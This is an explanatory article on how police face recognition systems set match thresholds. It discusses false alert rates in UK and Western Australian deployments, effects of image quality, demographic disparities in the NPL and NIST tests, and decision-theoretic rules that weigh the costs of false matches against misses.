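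The formula can explain the early figures without any major fault in the software. Mansfield gives a TPIR of about 72% and an FPIR of about 0.1% for earlier versions, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 people. If one passer-by in 5,000 is on the list, seven in eight alerts are false at those rates.

SW Londoner reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests in 2025. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 0.0003%, roughly 300 times lower than in the early trials. If those 12 were 0.56% of all alerts, the cameras raised about 2,100. The force had raised its threshold to 0.64 since the early trials, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

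The prior was probably fairly high too. About one face in 1,600 produced a correct alert. If the cameras caught 79% of listed people, as in the laboratory at a threshold of 0.64, about one passer-by in 1,300 was on the list. This estimate is rough, and it counts a person who passes twice as two people. It is plausible because the force sends its cameras to areas with more crime and lists people under court conditions as well as fugitives.

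The police decide for themselves which alerts were false. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, said forces in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework" when they make claims about accuracy. Generous counting can't easily explain a drop this large, since a large number of wrongly stopped people would probably complain, but nobody outside the police has checked each alert.

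### False alerts per face and per alert

Public arguments about live face recognition are often about what to divide the false alerts by. In Western Australia's trial, the police divided their nine incorrect alerts by the number of faces scanned and announced an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation, according to Bot Mutiny. Radar Digital divides the same nine by the number of alerts and gets 3.08%. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because very few faces set off an alert.

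| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | over 3.5 million | about 2,100 | 12 | 0.0003% | 0.56% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The rail trial has the lowest error rate per face of the three and the highest per alert. When listed people are rare, the rate per face is almost the same as FPIR, and it suits someone who wants to know the risk of walking past a camera. An officer deciding how firmly to treat the person who has just set off an alert needs the rate per alert, which is one minus the precision. A force that quotes only the rate per face makes its system look good wherever it puts the cameras. Critics who quote only the rate per alert can also mislead, because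 that rate can be high even when a camera has inconvenienced only one person in half a million.

A third figure measures what happened after the alert. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, objected that most people flagged by the Metropolitan Police's cameras were not wanted for arrest. Almost every alert could still be correct, because the watchlist includes people, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers only want to check. In Western Australia, the police reported 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and ten welfare checks. Arrests were at most 42% of alerts, and *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the police figures don't make clear how the arrests and alerts are linked.

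Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces, led to 962 arrests and wrongly flagged ten people, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

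The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the proportion of black people among those scanned. If half were black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a third were black, this would happen about 0.3% of the time, and ten alerts would be enough to suggest that the software flags black passers-by more often.

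## Does one threshold give the same error rate for every image and every group?

One threshold gives different error rates for different images and groups. The FPIR and miss rate from a test are averages over its photographs and people. A blurred probe scores lower against the right person's record, so a fixed threshold misses more people when the images are poor. Photographs of different people also score higher against each other in some demographic groups than in others, so the same threshold returns false matches more often for the groups where these scores are higher.

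### A fixed threshold on poor images

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured how far the best threshold moves as images get worse. They built nine galleries from mugshots of up to 12,926 Black men, with one to four photographs of each. The probes were the most recent photographs of 2,123 of these men, in four versions: the original, a blurred copy, and copies shrunk to 18 × 18 and 14 × 14 pixels, the smaller of which leaves about five pixels between the eyes. They compared mated and non-mated searches in each of the 36 combinations of gallery and probe quality.

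They fixed the threshold at 0.495, the value at which the two kinds of error were equally common on the original photographs. For comparison, they used the same rule to find the best threshold for each combination. No agency could do that in practice, because it requires knowing which searches are mated. The table gives results for the gallery with two photographs of each of the 12,926 men. A method "accepts" a search if it reports that the person is in the gallery, which is right for mated searches and wrong for non-mated ones. The last column shows an alternative to thresholds, explained below.

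| Probe | Best threshold | Fixed threshold: mated / non-mated accepted | Best threshold: mated / non-mated accepted | Ten matchers agree: mated / non-mated accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.495 | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 100% / 6.1% |
| Blurred | 0.368 | 33.0% / 0.0% | 91.1% / 9.0% | 86.3% / 2.7% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 0.373 | 33.0% / 0.0% | 89.5% / 10.8% | 84.2% / 3.3% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.322 | 0.9% / 0.0% | 64.4% / 34.9% | 33.0% / 1.6% |

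Across the nine galleries, the fixed threshold accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of mated searches with the smallest faces. It also produced no false positives on those images, so an agency that monitored only false positives would not notice that the system was missing nearly all of the mated searches. The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519, mostly because of image quality. At any one quality level, changing the gallery moved it by at most 0.064, though all of these galleries were far smaller than a national database.

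Even the best threshold does not restore the lost accuracy. On the smallest faces, it still accepted about a third of non-mated searches, because the scores for correct matches had fallen into the range of scores for strangers.

A threshold tuned to the worst images would also do badly on sharp ones. Strangers' scores fall as images get worse, so a threshold of 0.322, which accepted 34.9% of non-mated searches with the smallest faces, would probably accept a larger share with sharp probes. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found the same pattern with computer-generated faces. At a fixed threshold, false positives were most common when the image was close to its original quality, and misses rose with blur and low resolution. Their gallery held only 167 faces, so the pattern is more informative than the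 rates.

Sunglasses have much the same effect as strong blur. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, digitally added dark glasses to 15,088 photographs. With one algorithm, the correct person's scores fell by about 2.7 standard deviations, while the best-matching stranger's scores shifted by less than half of one. Blur and sunglasses together shifted the correct person's scores by more than five standard deviations. Adding sunglasses to the gallery photographs as well recovered about 38% of the lost accuracy.

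An agency could set the threshold according to the quality of the probe, but Pangelinan and colleagues consider this infeasible because it cannot know in advance what mixture of defects its images will have. That seems too pessimistic to me, at least for resolution, which software can measure before the search. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026), a study from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, offers some support for adjusting by quality. Geradts converted scores into likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a score is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. Taking image quality into account in the conversion reduced a standard measure of its error from 0.44 to 0.26 for one algorithm on simulated video. These were one-to-one comparisons, and nobody has shown that the gain carries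 over to a search of millions of records.

### Agreement between matchers instead of a threshold

Pangelinan and colleagues propose dropping the threshold. They run the same search with ten matchers, copies of one face recognition network trained from different random starting points, and accept the result only if all ten rank the same person first. If the right person is in the gallery, each matcher should rank them first. If not, each matcher ranks the most similar stranger first, and the ten usually don't all return the same one.

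The method needs no adjustment for image quality. On degraded images, its overall accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the best threshold's, but it made different mistakes. On the smallest faces, it accepted only 28% to 46% of mated searches, depending on the gallery, and 2% to 3% of non-mated ones. When it accepted a mated search, the agreed person was the right one at least 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the best threshold.

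That 97% leaves out the non-mated searches. If half of all searches are mated, the table's figures imply that about 94% of the results accepted by agreement on the smallest faces would be correct, compared with about half for the best threshold. The threshold does better on sharp images, because all ten matchers agree on the same stranger in 6% of non-mated searches. If only one search in ten is mated, about 65% of the results accepted by agreement on these images would be correct, compared with 98% for the threshold.

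The comparison on poor images also isn't entirely fair to thresholds. The researchers set theirs to balance the two kinds of error, and they don't report how many mated searches would pass a threshold strict enough to accept only 2% of non-mated ones. The method still requires choosing the number of matchers, which works much like a threshold. With two matchers instead of ten, 35% to 40% of non-mated searches with sharp probes passed.

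The researchers simulated blur and low resolution, one defect at a time, and used only photographs of Black men. The matchers shared a design and training data, and more varied ones might agree less often on either a stranger or the right person. The largest gallery had about 13,000 people. A gallery of millions contains closer look-alikes, including twins, and all ten matchers could agree on one of them. The researchers name this as the main way the method could fail.

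### Using a person's other photographs

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) also avoids relying on the score, but does so by using a person's other photographs. Many people in a police gallery have several on file. If the top result is the right person, their other photographs should also rank near the top. A stranger may come first because of a similar beard, expression or lighting in one picture, but that stranger's other pictures should rank much lower. The researchers trained a small neural network to distinguish these patterns using the ranks of three other photographs of the top-ranked person.

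With a recent face recognition network and probes of Black men, the method classified 97.7% of searches correctly as mated or non-mated on mugshots, 97.4% on blurred images and 93.3% on low-resolution images. With FaceNet, an older network, accuracy on low-resolution images fell to 50–54%, close to chance.

The paper reports only about 71% accuracy for a score threshold on the same mugshots, but that threshold was set for an FPIR of one in 10,000, so most of its errors were presumably misses. Pangelinan and colleagues got 99.8% accuracy from a balanced threshold on similar photographs. The rank method therefore probably does better than a score threshold only on poor images. It also can't check a match to someone with only one photograph on file. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and image type, so an agency would have to decide which one to use for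 each probe.

### How the gallery's make-up affects each group

The formula FPIR ≈ N × FMR assumes that every pair of strangers has the same chance of a false match. NIST extends it to groups that differ. Let FMR_ij be the false match rate between a probe from group i and a record from group j, and let n_j be the number of records from group j. The FPIR for people in group i is then:

FPIR_i = 1 − Π_j (1 − FMR_ij)^(n_j) ≈ Σ_j FMR_ij × n_j

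Π_j is the product over all the groups and Σ_j is the sum over them. The sum is a good approximation when it is far below 1.

Suppose two different people from group A falsely match once in 10 million comparisons, two from group B once in a million, and a person from A and a person from B once in 100 million. The gallery holds 100,000 people.

| Gallery | FPIR for group A | FPIR for group B | Ratio |
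|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 from A, 20,000 from B | 0.82% | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 50,000 from each | 0.55% | 5.1% | 9 |
| 20,000 from A, 80,000 from B | 0.28% | 8.0% | 29 |

The algorithm and threshold are the same in every row, but the ratio between the groups changes more than tenfold. Even an algorithm with the same false match rate within each group can give unequal FPIRs. If false matches occurred only within groups and at the same rate, group A's FPIR in the first gallery would be four times group B's because group A has four times as many records.

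The number of false positives also depends on who gets searched. If police ran 9,000 non-mated searches for people from group A and 1,000 for people from group B against the first gallery, they would get about 74 false positives from A and 21 from B. Group B would make up 10% of the searches but 22% of the false positives.

According to NIST, false match rates for fingerprints and irises are widely thought not to depend on demographic group, so this problem mainly concerns faces. Neither the formula nor its simpler version applies to algorithms that adjust their scores to the gallery.

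### The British results by group

The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test of the Police National Database software used a gallery with about 30,000 images from each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes, so unequal numbers of records can't explain the differences in the results.

| Threshold | FPIR: White | FPIR: Asian | FPIR: Black | FPIR: Black women | TPIR: White | TPIR: Asian | TPIR: Black |
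|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR for Black volunteers was more than 100 times the rate for white volunteers. The exact ratio is unreliable because the white rate, 0.04% of roughly 1,600 searches, is about one false positive. But the gap is too large to be chance. Although the rate for Black women comes from only 60 women, its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so it is still far above the white rate.

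The average for Black volunteers combines very different rates for men and women. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At 0.90, where nobody had a false positive, the software found only 83% of the Black men, the lowest figure for any group. The FPIR also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

In a search for a suspect, a false positive harms the person whose record comes up, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe. The laboratory estimated which groups these people would come from if searches had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up about 1% of searches and 9% of top-ranked false candidates. Asian men would make up 7% of searches and 27% of false candidates, and white men 69% and 29%.

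The real database is probably less balanced than the test gallery. If its 19 million images had the same mix as arrests, it would hold about six times as many images of Black women as the test gallery and more than 400 times as many images of white men. By NIST's formula, every group's FPIR would then be higher than in the test, with the largest increase for white men, so the ratios between groups would be smaller. This calculation assumes that the software compares the probe with each record separately.

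### From NIST's 2019 study to newer algorithms

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) is the standard reference on these differences. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three.

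In one-to-one comparisons of good application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Among US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and the elderly also had more than middle-aged adults.

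Misses and false positives differ between groups for different reasons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that tracks current algorithms, attributes many differences in misses to photography, such as underexposure of dark skin or a camera set at the wrong height, and better pictures reduce these differences. False positives differ between groups even with excellent photographs, because two people's faces can be similar and an algorithm may have been trained on too few faces from some groups.

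Some one-to-many algorithms in the 2019 study, including Idemia's and NEC-3, had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. These algorithms were also among the minority whose FPIR hardly changes with gallery size. In August 2026, Idemia Public Security said that its latest algorithm was in the top tier for FPIR fairness in NIST's tests.

NPL (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's companion report, tested an Idemia algorithm on the same volunteers as the Police National Database software. The highest score between a volunteer and a stranger was 3051, and the lowest score for a correct match was 3981. Any threshold between them gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group. The analysis left out the one pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were as high as those of correct matches.

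Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a lower threshold with an overall FPIR of 5%, FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant. At a higher threshold that missed 5% of mated searches overall, the software missed 9.8% of those for Black women and 4.7% of those for Black men. Raising the threshold far above 3981 as a precaution would therefore make the miss rates unequal again.

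The volunteers' photographs were of good quality, and poor ones may remove the gap between the two sets of scores. Geradts tested a commercial system and seven open-source ones on computer-generated faces from 18 ancestry groups. The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On simulated security-camera images, Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches, while European faces had very few. The newest open-source system was the most accurate on still images but had the widest differences between groups on video.

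Computer-generated faces can exaggerate the differences between groups. One image generator made people in some groups look too alike, and the effect was half as large with a second generator. Two sets of real photographs showed differences in the same direction, and white faces in them had 0.13 to 0.17 times the average false match rate.

### What an agency can do about it

Raising the threshold for everyone is the simplest remedy. In the British test, a threshold of 0.90 removed every false positive, but the miss rate was 13.1% for Black volunteers, 8.7% for white ones and 2.1% for Asian ones. A miss seldom harms the person in the probe, but it can leave a crime unsolved, which harms the victims. At 0.85, Black and white volunteers had almost the same TPIR, and the FPIR for Black women was 1.2%, so raising the threshold to 0.85 gives most of the benefit. British police forces objected to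 a higher threshold because it gave them fewer leads, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

If scores between different people have an exponential tail with scale β, a group with ten times the average false match rate needs a threshold 2.3β higher to bring its rate down to the average. Applying that higher threshold to everyone causes more misses in other groups, especially for poor-quality images, because their correct matches already score low.

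Separate thresholds for each group would avoid some of those misses. Black women had an FPIR of 1.2% at a threshold of 0.85, and white volunteers would reach the same rate somewhere between 0.75 and 0.80. That lower threshold would find about 99% of white volunteers instead of 97%. But the person in a probe is unknown, so somebody would have to guess their group, often from a poor picture. The software Geradts used to sort one set of real faces into groups was right only 54% of the time. The groups would also have to be narrow, since Black men and Black women need different thresholds.

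The legal objection to these thresholds is that police would treat people differently because of their race. In the United States, courts apply strict scrutiny when government classifies people by race, so the government must show a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-off scores by race in employment tests. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 does not generally allow direct race discrimination to be justified. A single threshold with unequal error rates is easier to defend in both countries because the inequality results from the rule but is not written into it. But Cuellar and colleagues argue that unequal error rates themselves put equal protection at risk, so the law does not settle which policy is fairer.

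Researchers sometimes use a separate threshold for each group in tests, which makes an algorithm look fairer than it will be in use. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that the international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends using one threshold for all groups and reporting each group's error rates separately.

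Some algorithms already adjust scores to keep FPIR stable. Such adjustments can also narrow the differences between groups, without anyone having to guess a person's group. Geradts adjusted each probe's scores according to how closely it resembled a fixed set of 600 faces of mixed origin. On simulated video, the ratio of the highest group false match rate to the lowest fell from 33 to 12, and the miss rate fell from 53% to 30%.

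Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, found that standard adjustments of this kind did not make five face recognition networks fairer at strict thresholds. Adding information about demographic groups improved fairness, but that again requires labels. These findings may be compatible with Geradts's result, because Geradts set the threshold at a false match rate of one in 1,000, far looser than a large search needs. Stronger adjustments probably exist, since Grother and colleagues could detect no difference between groups in some commercial algorithms. They note that one developer, Idemia, has publicly described how it achieved this.

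For good photographs, replacing the algorithm is the remedy with the best evidence. The Police National Database still used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the laboratory tested it, although version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says later versions have much less bias. The Home Office plans to use the Idemia algorithm in a new national matching service, according to its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025). On the laboratory's photographs, that change would allow one threshold to work for every group. For images from security cameras, Geradts's results give no reason to expect a more accurate algorithm to be fairer.

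## How should a threshold follow from the costs of the two errors?

The best threshold depends on how bad a false match is compared with a miss and on how likely a search is to be mated. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a rule that combines these two factors with the algorithm's error rates. Alex Biedermann, Franco Taroni, Simone Gittelson and others connected to the University of Lausanne have worked out this rule for fingerprints and DNA, and it applies to face searches with little change.

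### Deriving the rule

Suppose that the best-scoring record in a search has the score s, and that p is the probability, given that score, that the record belongs to the person in the probe. If the software reports the record, it makes a false match with probability 1 − p, at a cost C_F. If it withholds the record, it makes a miss with probability p, at a cost C_M. Reporting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_F is less than p × C_M, which means:

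p / (1 − p) > C_F / C_M

Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni (2016), in *The decisionalization of individualization*, derive this condition for an examiner who must decide whether to name a suspect as the source of a fingermark. The left side is the odds that the suspect is the source. If the examiner considers a false identification 50 times as bad as a missed one, the odds must be above 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a wrongful arrest. The condition assigns no cost to correct decisions, so an agency that wants to count the officer time spent on correct matches has to add terms for it.

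The probability p depends on what the investigator knew before the search and on what the score adds. The score's contribution is its likelihood ratio, LR(s), which is how many times more often a best score of s occurs in mated searches than in non-mated ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the search are the prior odds, π / (1 − π), multiplied by LR(s). Substituting this into the condition and rearranging gives the rule:

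Report the match if LR(s) > (C_F / C_M) × ((1 − π) / π)

The first factor on the right is the cost ratio. The second is the odds against the search being mated, which is 1 if half of all searches are mated and 999 if one in a thousand is. Higher scores normally have higher likelihood ratios, so anything that increases the right side also raises the threshold. Because the two factors multiply, rarer targets have the same effect as a higher cost ratio. If one search in a thousand is mated and the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be the same as if half were mated and a false match were 999 times as bad as a miss.

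When the prior is low, even very strong evidence may not justify naming a suspect. Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni (2018), in *Analysing and exemplifying forensic conclusion criteria in terms of Bayesian decision theory*, consider a DNA match with a likelihood ratio of a billion. If the other evidence puts the odds at a million to one against the suspect, the match brings them to a thousand to one in favour. Naming the suspect is then justified only if a false identification is less than a thousand times as bad as a missed one.

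### Likelihood ratios from the British test

The National Physical Laboratory's five operating points for the Police National Database software give rough likelihood ratios. When the threshold is lowered from one point to the next, the rise in TPIR is the share of mated searches in which the right record scored between the two thresholds, and the rise in FPIR is the share of non-mated searches in which the highest-scoring record did. Dividing the rise in TPIR by the rise in FPIR gives the average likelihood ratio for scores between those thresholds.

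| Best score | Share of mated searches | Share of non-mated searches | Average likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | Too high to measure |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.2% | 27.5 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.64 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 0.048 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 0.015 |
| Below 0.70 | 0.2% | 67.4% | 0.003 |

In this test, scores around 0.82 were more common in non-mated searches than in mated ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 27.5 to 0.64 between neighbouring bands, so the threshold with the lowest expected cost changes little over a wide range of error costs. The 27.5 is imprecise because the 0.2% in that row represents only about eight searches.

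### A worked example

The expected cost of a search at a given threshold adds up the two errors:

Expected cost = π × miss rate × C_M + (1 − π) × FPIR × C_F

The table gives the expected cost of 1,000 searches at each threshold, counting one miss as one unit. The bottom row gives the cost of not searching, which misses everyone.

| Threshold | Prior 1/2, false match costs 0.1 | Prior 1/2, false match costs 1 | Prior 1/2, false match costs 10 | Prior 1/2, false match costs 100 | Prior 1/1,000, false match costs 1 |
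|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 113 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 6.4 | 18.5 | 140 | 1,355 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 9.1 | 68.0 | 658 | 6,553 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 17.3 | 164 | 1,631 | 16,301 | 326 |
| No search | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |

With a prior of one half, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is 0.80 if a false match costs a tenth as much as a miss, 0.85 if it costs the same or ten times as much, and 0.90 if it costs a hundred times as much. With a prior of one in a thousand and equal costs, the best threshold is 0.90, and every lower threshold is worse than not searching.

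The likelihood ratios in the earlier table mark the points at which the best threshold changes. With a prior of one half, 0.85 has the lowest expected cost of the five thresholds as long as a false match is between 0.64 and 27.5 times as bad as a miss. An agency therefore needs only a rough idea of the cost ratio. Even if it knew only that a false match was between 0.1 and 100 times as bad as a miss, 0.85 would still be a sensible choice, because its expected cost is never more than 2.8 times that of the best threshold. The maximum is 6.4 times for 0.90 and 33 times for 0.80.

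The prior matters more, because it can differ by a factor of a thousand between a criminal investigation and a street camera. The costs at 0.90 are also too low, because they are based on a measured FPIR of zero, and the true rate could be about 0.08%. At that rate, 0.90 would still be the best choice in the last two columns. But with a prior of one in a thousand and a false match ten times as bad as a miss, not searching would have a lower cost than searching at any of the five thresholds.

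### Where the cost ratio comes from

Forensic scientists often object that nobody knows these costs, and Biedermann and colleagues respond with a thought experiment that decision theorists use to measure preferences. The decision-maker compares missing an identification for certain with a gamble that gives a correct identification with probability α and a false one with probability 1 − α. If the two are equally attractive at some value of α, a false identification is 1 / (1 − α) times as bad as a missed one. At an α of 98%, for example, it is 50 times as bad. Someone who will accept no risk of a false identification has an infinite cost ratio and can never identify anybody. Examiners do identify people, so in practice they accept some risk.

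Existing thresholds also imply cost ratios, intended or not. Swiss courts treat paternity as practically proven at a probability of 99.8%, assuming even prior odds. Biedermann and colleagues calculate that this threshold makes sense only if wrongly declaring a man the father is less than 499 times as bad as wrongly clearing him. New York law presumes paternity at 95%, for which the limit is 19 times.

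The same calculation works for a face search. If half of its searches are mated, an agency that runs the British software at a threshold of 0.80 acts as though a false match were 0.05 to 0.64 times as bad as a miss. If only one in ten is mated, the range falls to 0.005 to 0.07. Few officials would defend those values for searches that can lead to an arrest, although they might be reasonable if a reviewer discards almost every false match.

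William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Biedermann and colleagues, following the legal scholar David Kaye, point out that this ratio describes how often each error happens, not how bad each one is. In the British test, for example, with a prior of one half, a threshold of 0.85 produces 13 misses for every false match, and it has the lowest expected loss of the five thresholds whether a false match is as bad as a miss or 25 times as bad.

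### Other rules for choosing a threshold

Many agencies and testers cap the FPIR and choose the threshold that gives the fewest misses within the cap. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved that a cut-off on the likelihood ratio gives the fewest misses for any false positive rate. NIST compares face algorithms this way by reporting their miss rates at an FPIR of 0.1%. Among the five British thresholds, a cap of 0.1% gives a threshold of 0.90, 1% gives 0.85 and 3% gives 0.80.

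A cap is easy to audit, and an agency can apply it without knowing the prior or agreeing on the costs of the two errors. But the same cap implies very different costs in different settings. Choosing 0.85 is reasonable for many criminal investigations, but with a prior of one in a thousand, it makes sense only if a false match is less than a thirty-sixth as bad as a miss. If the cap stays fixed when the software improves, the agency finds more people but does not get fewer false matches.

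NIST's tests of speaker recognition, which decide whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, use costs directly. NIST (2016) scores each system by a detection cost function:

C_Det = C_Miss × P_Target × P_Miss + C_FalseAlarm × (1 − P_Target) × P_FalseAlarm

This is the expected cost formula in different notation. P_Target is the prior, and the test's organisers fix it in advance along with the two costs. They can change these values between rounds, and *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did so for the 2024 test. A system's cost therefore describes its performance for one assumed use, and the best system under one set of values may not be the best under another.

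For its speaker tests, NIST (2024) also requires systems to output the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each comparison. If those values are accurate, the threshold follows from the costs and the prior without further testing. For example, with equal costs and a prior of 1%, the likelihood ratio must exceed 99, which means its logarithm must exceed about 4.6. If the prior changes, the operator can recalculate the threshold. Face algorithms usually return no such value, so an operator has to measure the likelihood ratio that each score corresponds to.

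A third rule sets the threshold by how many alerts the staff can review, as in NIST's example of the passport office. If applications doubled and the staff didn't, the office would have to halve its FPIR, although neither error would have become more or less harmful. An office with spare staff could also err by lowering the threshold until everyone was busy. In the British test, with a prior of one half, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 would find 1.5 more people per 1,000 searches but return strangers in about 98 more searches. Review capacity therefore works better as an upper limit on alerts than as a way of choosing the threshold.

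### Disputes about the costs

Under the cost-based rule, enough solved crimes can make up for harm to an innocent person. Many lawyers reject this, and Biedermann and colleagues acknowledge that using expected loss to make legal decisions is controversial. They use expected loss to analyse decisions that people already make, and mainly argue that any threshold implies a trade-off, even if nobody states it. This limited argument seems right, because the only way to avoid false matches completely is never to report a match.

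The trade-off doesn't have to be a sum, however. Under the cost-based rule, an innocent person's risk depends on how many other searches are mated. If the two errors are equally costly and the prior probability that a search is mated rises from one in a thousand to one half, the best of the five thresholds falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and the risk of a false match in a non-mated search rises from about zero to 0.2%. The innocent person has done nothing to deserve the extra risk. A cap on FPIR prevents this, so there is good reason to use one where a match can lead to an arrest. Someone still has to choose the level of the cap, and the cost formula can show what a given level gives up in missed matches.

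A false match harms someone in the database, while a miss harms the victims of an unsolved crime. The agency that chooses the threshold suffers little of either harm directly, but it pays for the review time. Biedermann and colleagues observe that in paternity cases, a third person has to judge how society values the losses of the other two. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) argue in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* that forensic scientists have no special authority to make that judgment.

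FPIR may be the wrong quantity if each person returned is harmed, because it counts searches rather than people. The National Physical Laboratory also measures selectivity, the average number of candidates that a non-mated search returns above the threshold. Using selectivity instead of FPIR would count every person wrongly returned, and would make low thresholds look worse.

An average over everyone also hides differences between groups. With a prior of one half and a false match ten times as bad as a miss, 0.85 has the lowest total cost of the five thresholds. When the cost is calculated separately for each group from the laboratory's figures, the best threshold is 0.80 for white volunteers and 0.90 for Black women. These results rest on very few false positives, and the laboratory judged the differences in FPIR at 0.85 not statistically significant. But they show how a threshold that minimises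 the total cost can leave one group with more false matches than its own costs would justify.

The cost of a false match also depends on what happens next. If a reviewer discards it after a minute, only that minute is lost. If it leads to an arrest, someone may lose their job or their liberty. Suppose a wrongful arrest is as bad as 1,000 misses. If one false match in 1,000 leads to an arrest, the average false match is about as bad as one miss, and the best British threshold at a prior of one half is 0.85. If three in 100 do, the average false match is about as bad as 30 misses, and the best threshold is 0.90. To choose a threshold sensibly, an agency must decide what officers may do with a match.

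*Evolving from Inferences to Decisions in the Interpretation of Scientific Evidence* (Gittelson, 2013) discusses an extreme case that Fimmers and colleagues imagined in a debate about DNA databases. One person in a million shares the DNA profile, there are 100 million possible culprits, and the database holds a million of them. The true culprit is in neither group, and the courts convict on every match. Testing one suspect would then have a one-in-a-million chance of convicting an innocent person, while searching the database would have a 36.8% chance of returning exactly one person, also innocent. Fimmers and colleagues concluded that a match found by searching deserves less weight than a match with an existing suspect.

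Gittelson replies that a likelihood ratio isn't a decision, and that the high rate of wrongful convictions comes from convicting on every match. About 99 of the 99 million people outside the database would also match by chance. If all 100 million people were equally likely to be the source at the start, the person found would have about a 1% chance of being the source, and the rule would justify naming them only if a miss were more than 99 times as bad as a false match.

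### Two thresholds with a zone for further checks

A single threshold forces a choice between reporting a match and dropping it, even when the evidence is weak either way. Fingerprint examiners have a third option, "inconclusive", which critics call vague and Biedermann and colleagues defend in a 2019 paper. They give correct conclusions a value of 1, wrong ones a value of 0 and inconclusive ones a value α in between. The examiner should then identify the suspect if the probability that the suspect left the print is above α, exclude the suspect if it is below 1 − α, and otherwise report an inconclusive result. With α at 0.98, the cut-offs are 98% and 2%. An examiner who is more concerned about false identifications sets a higher α, which widens the inconclusive range.

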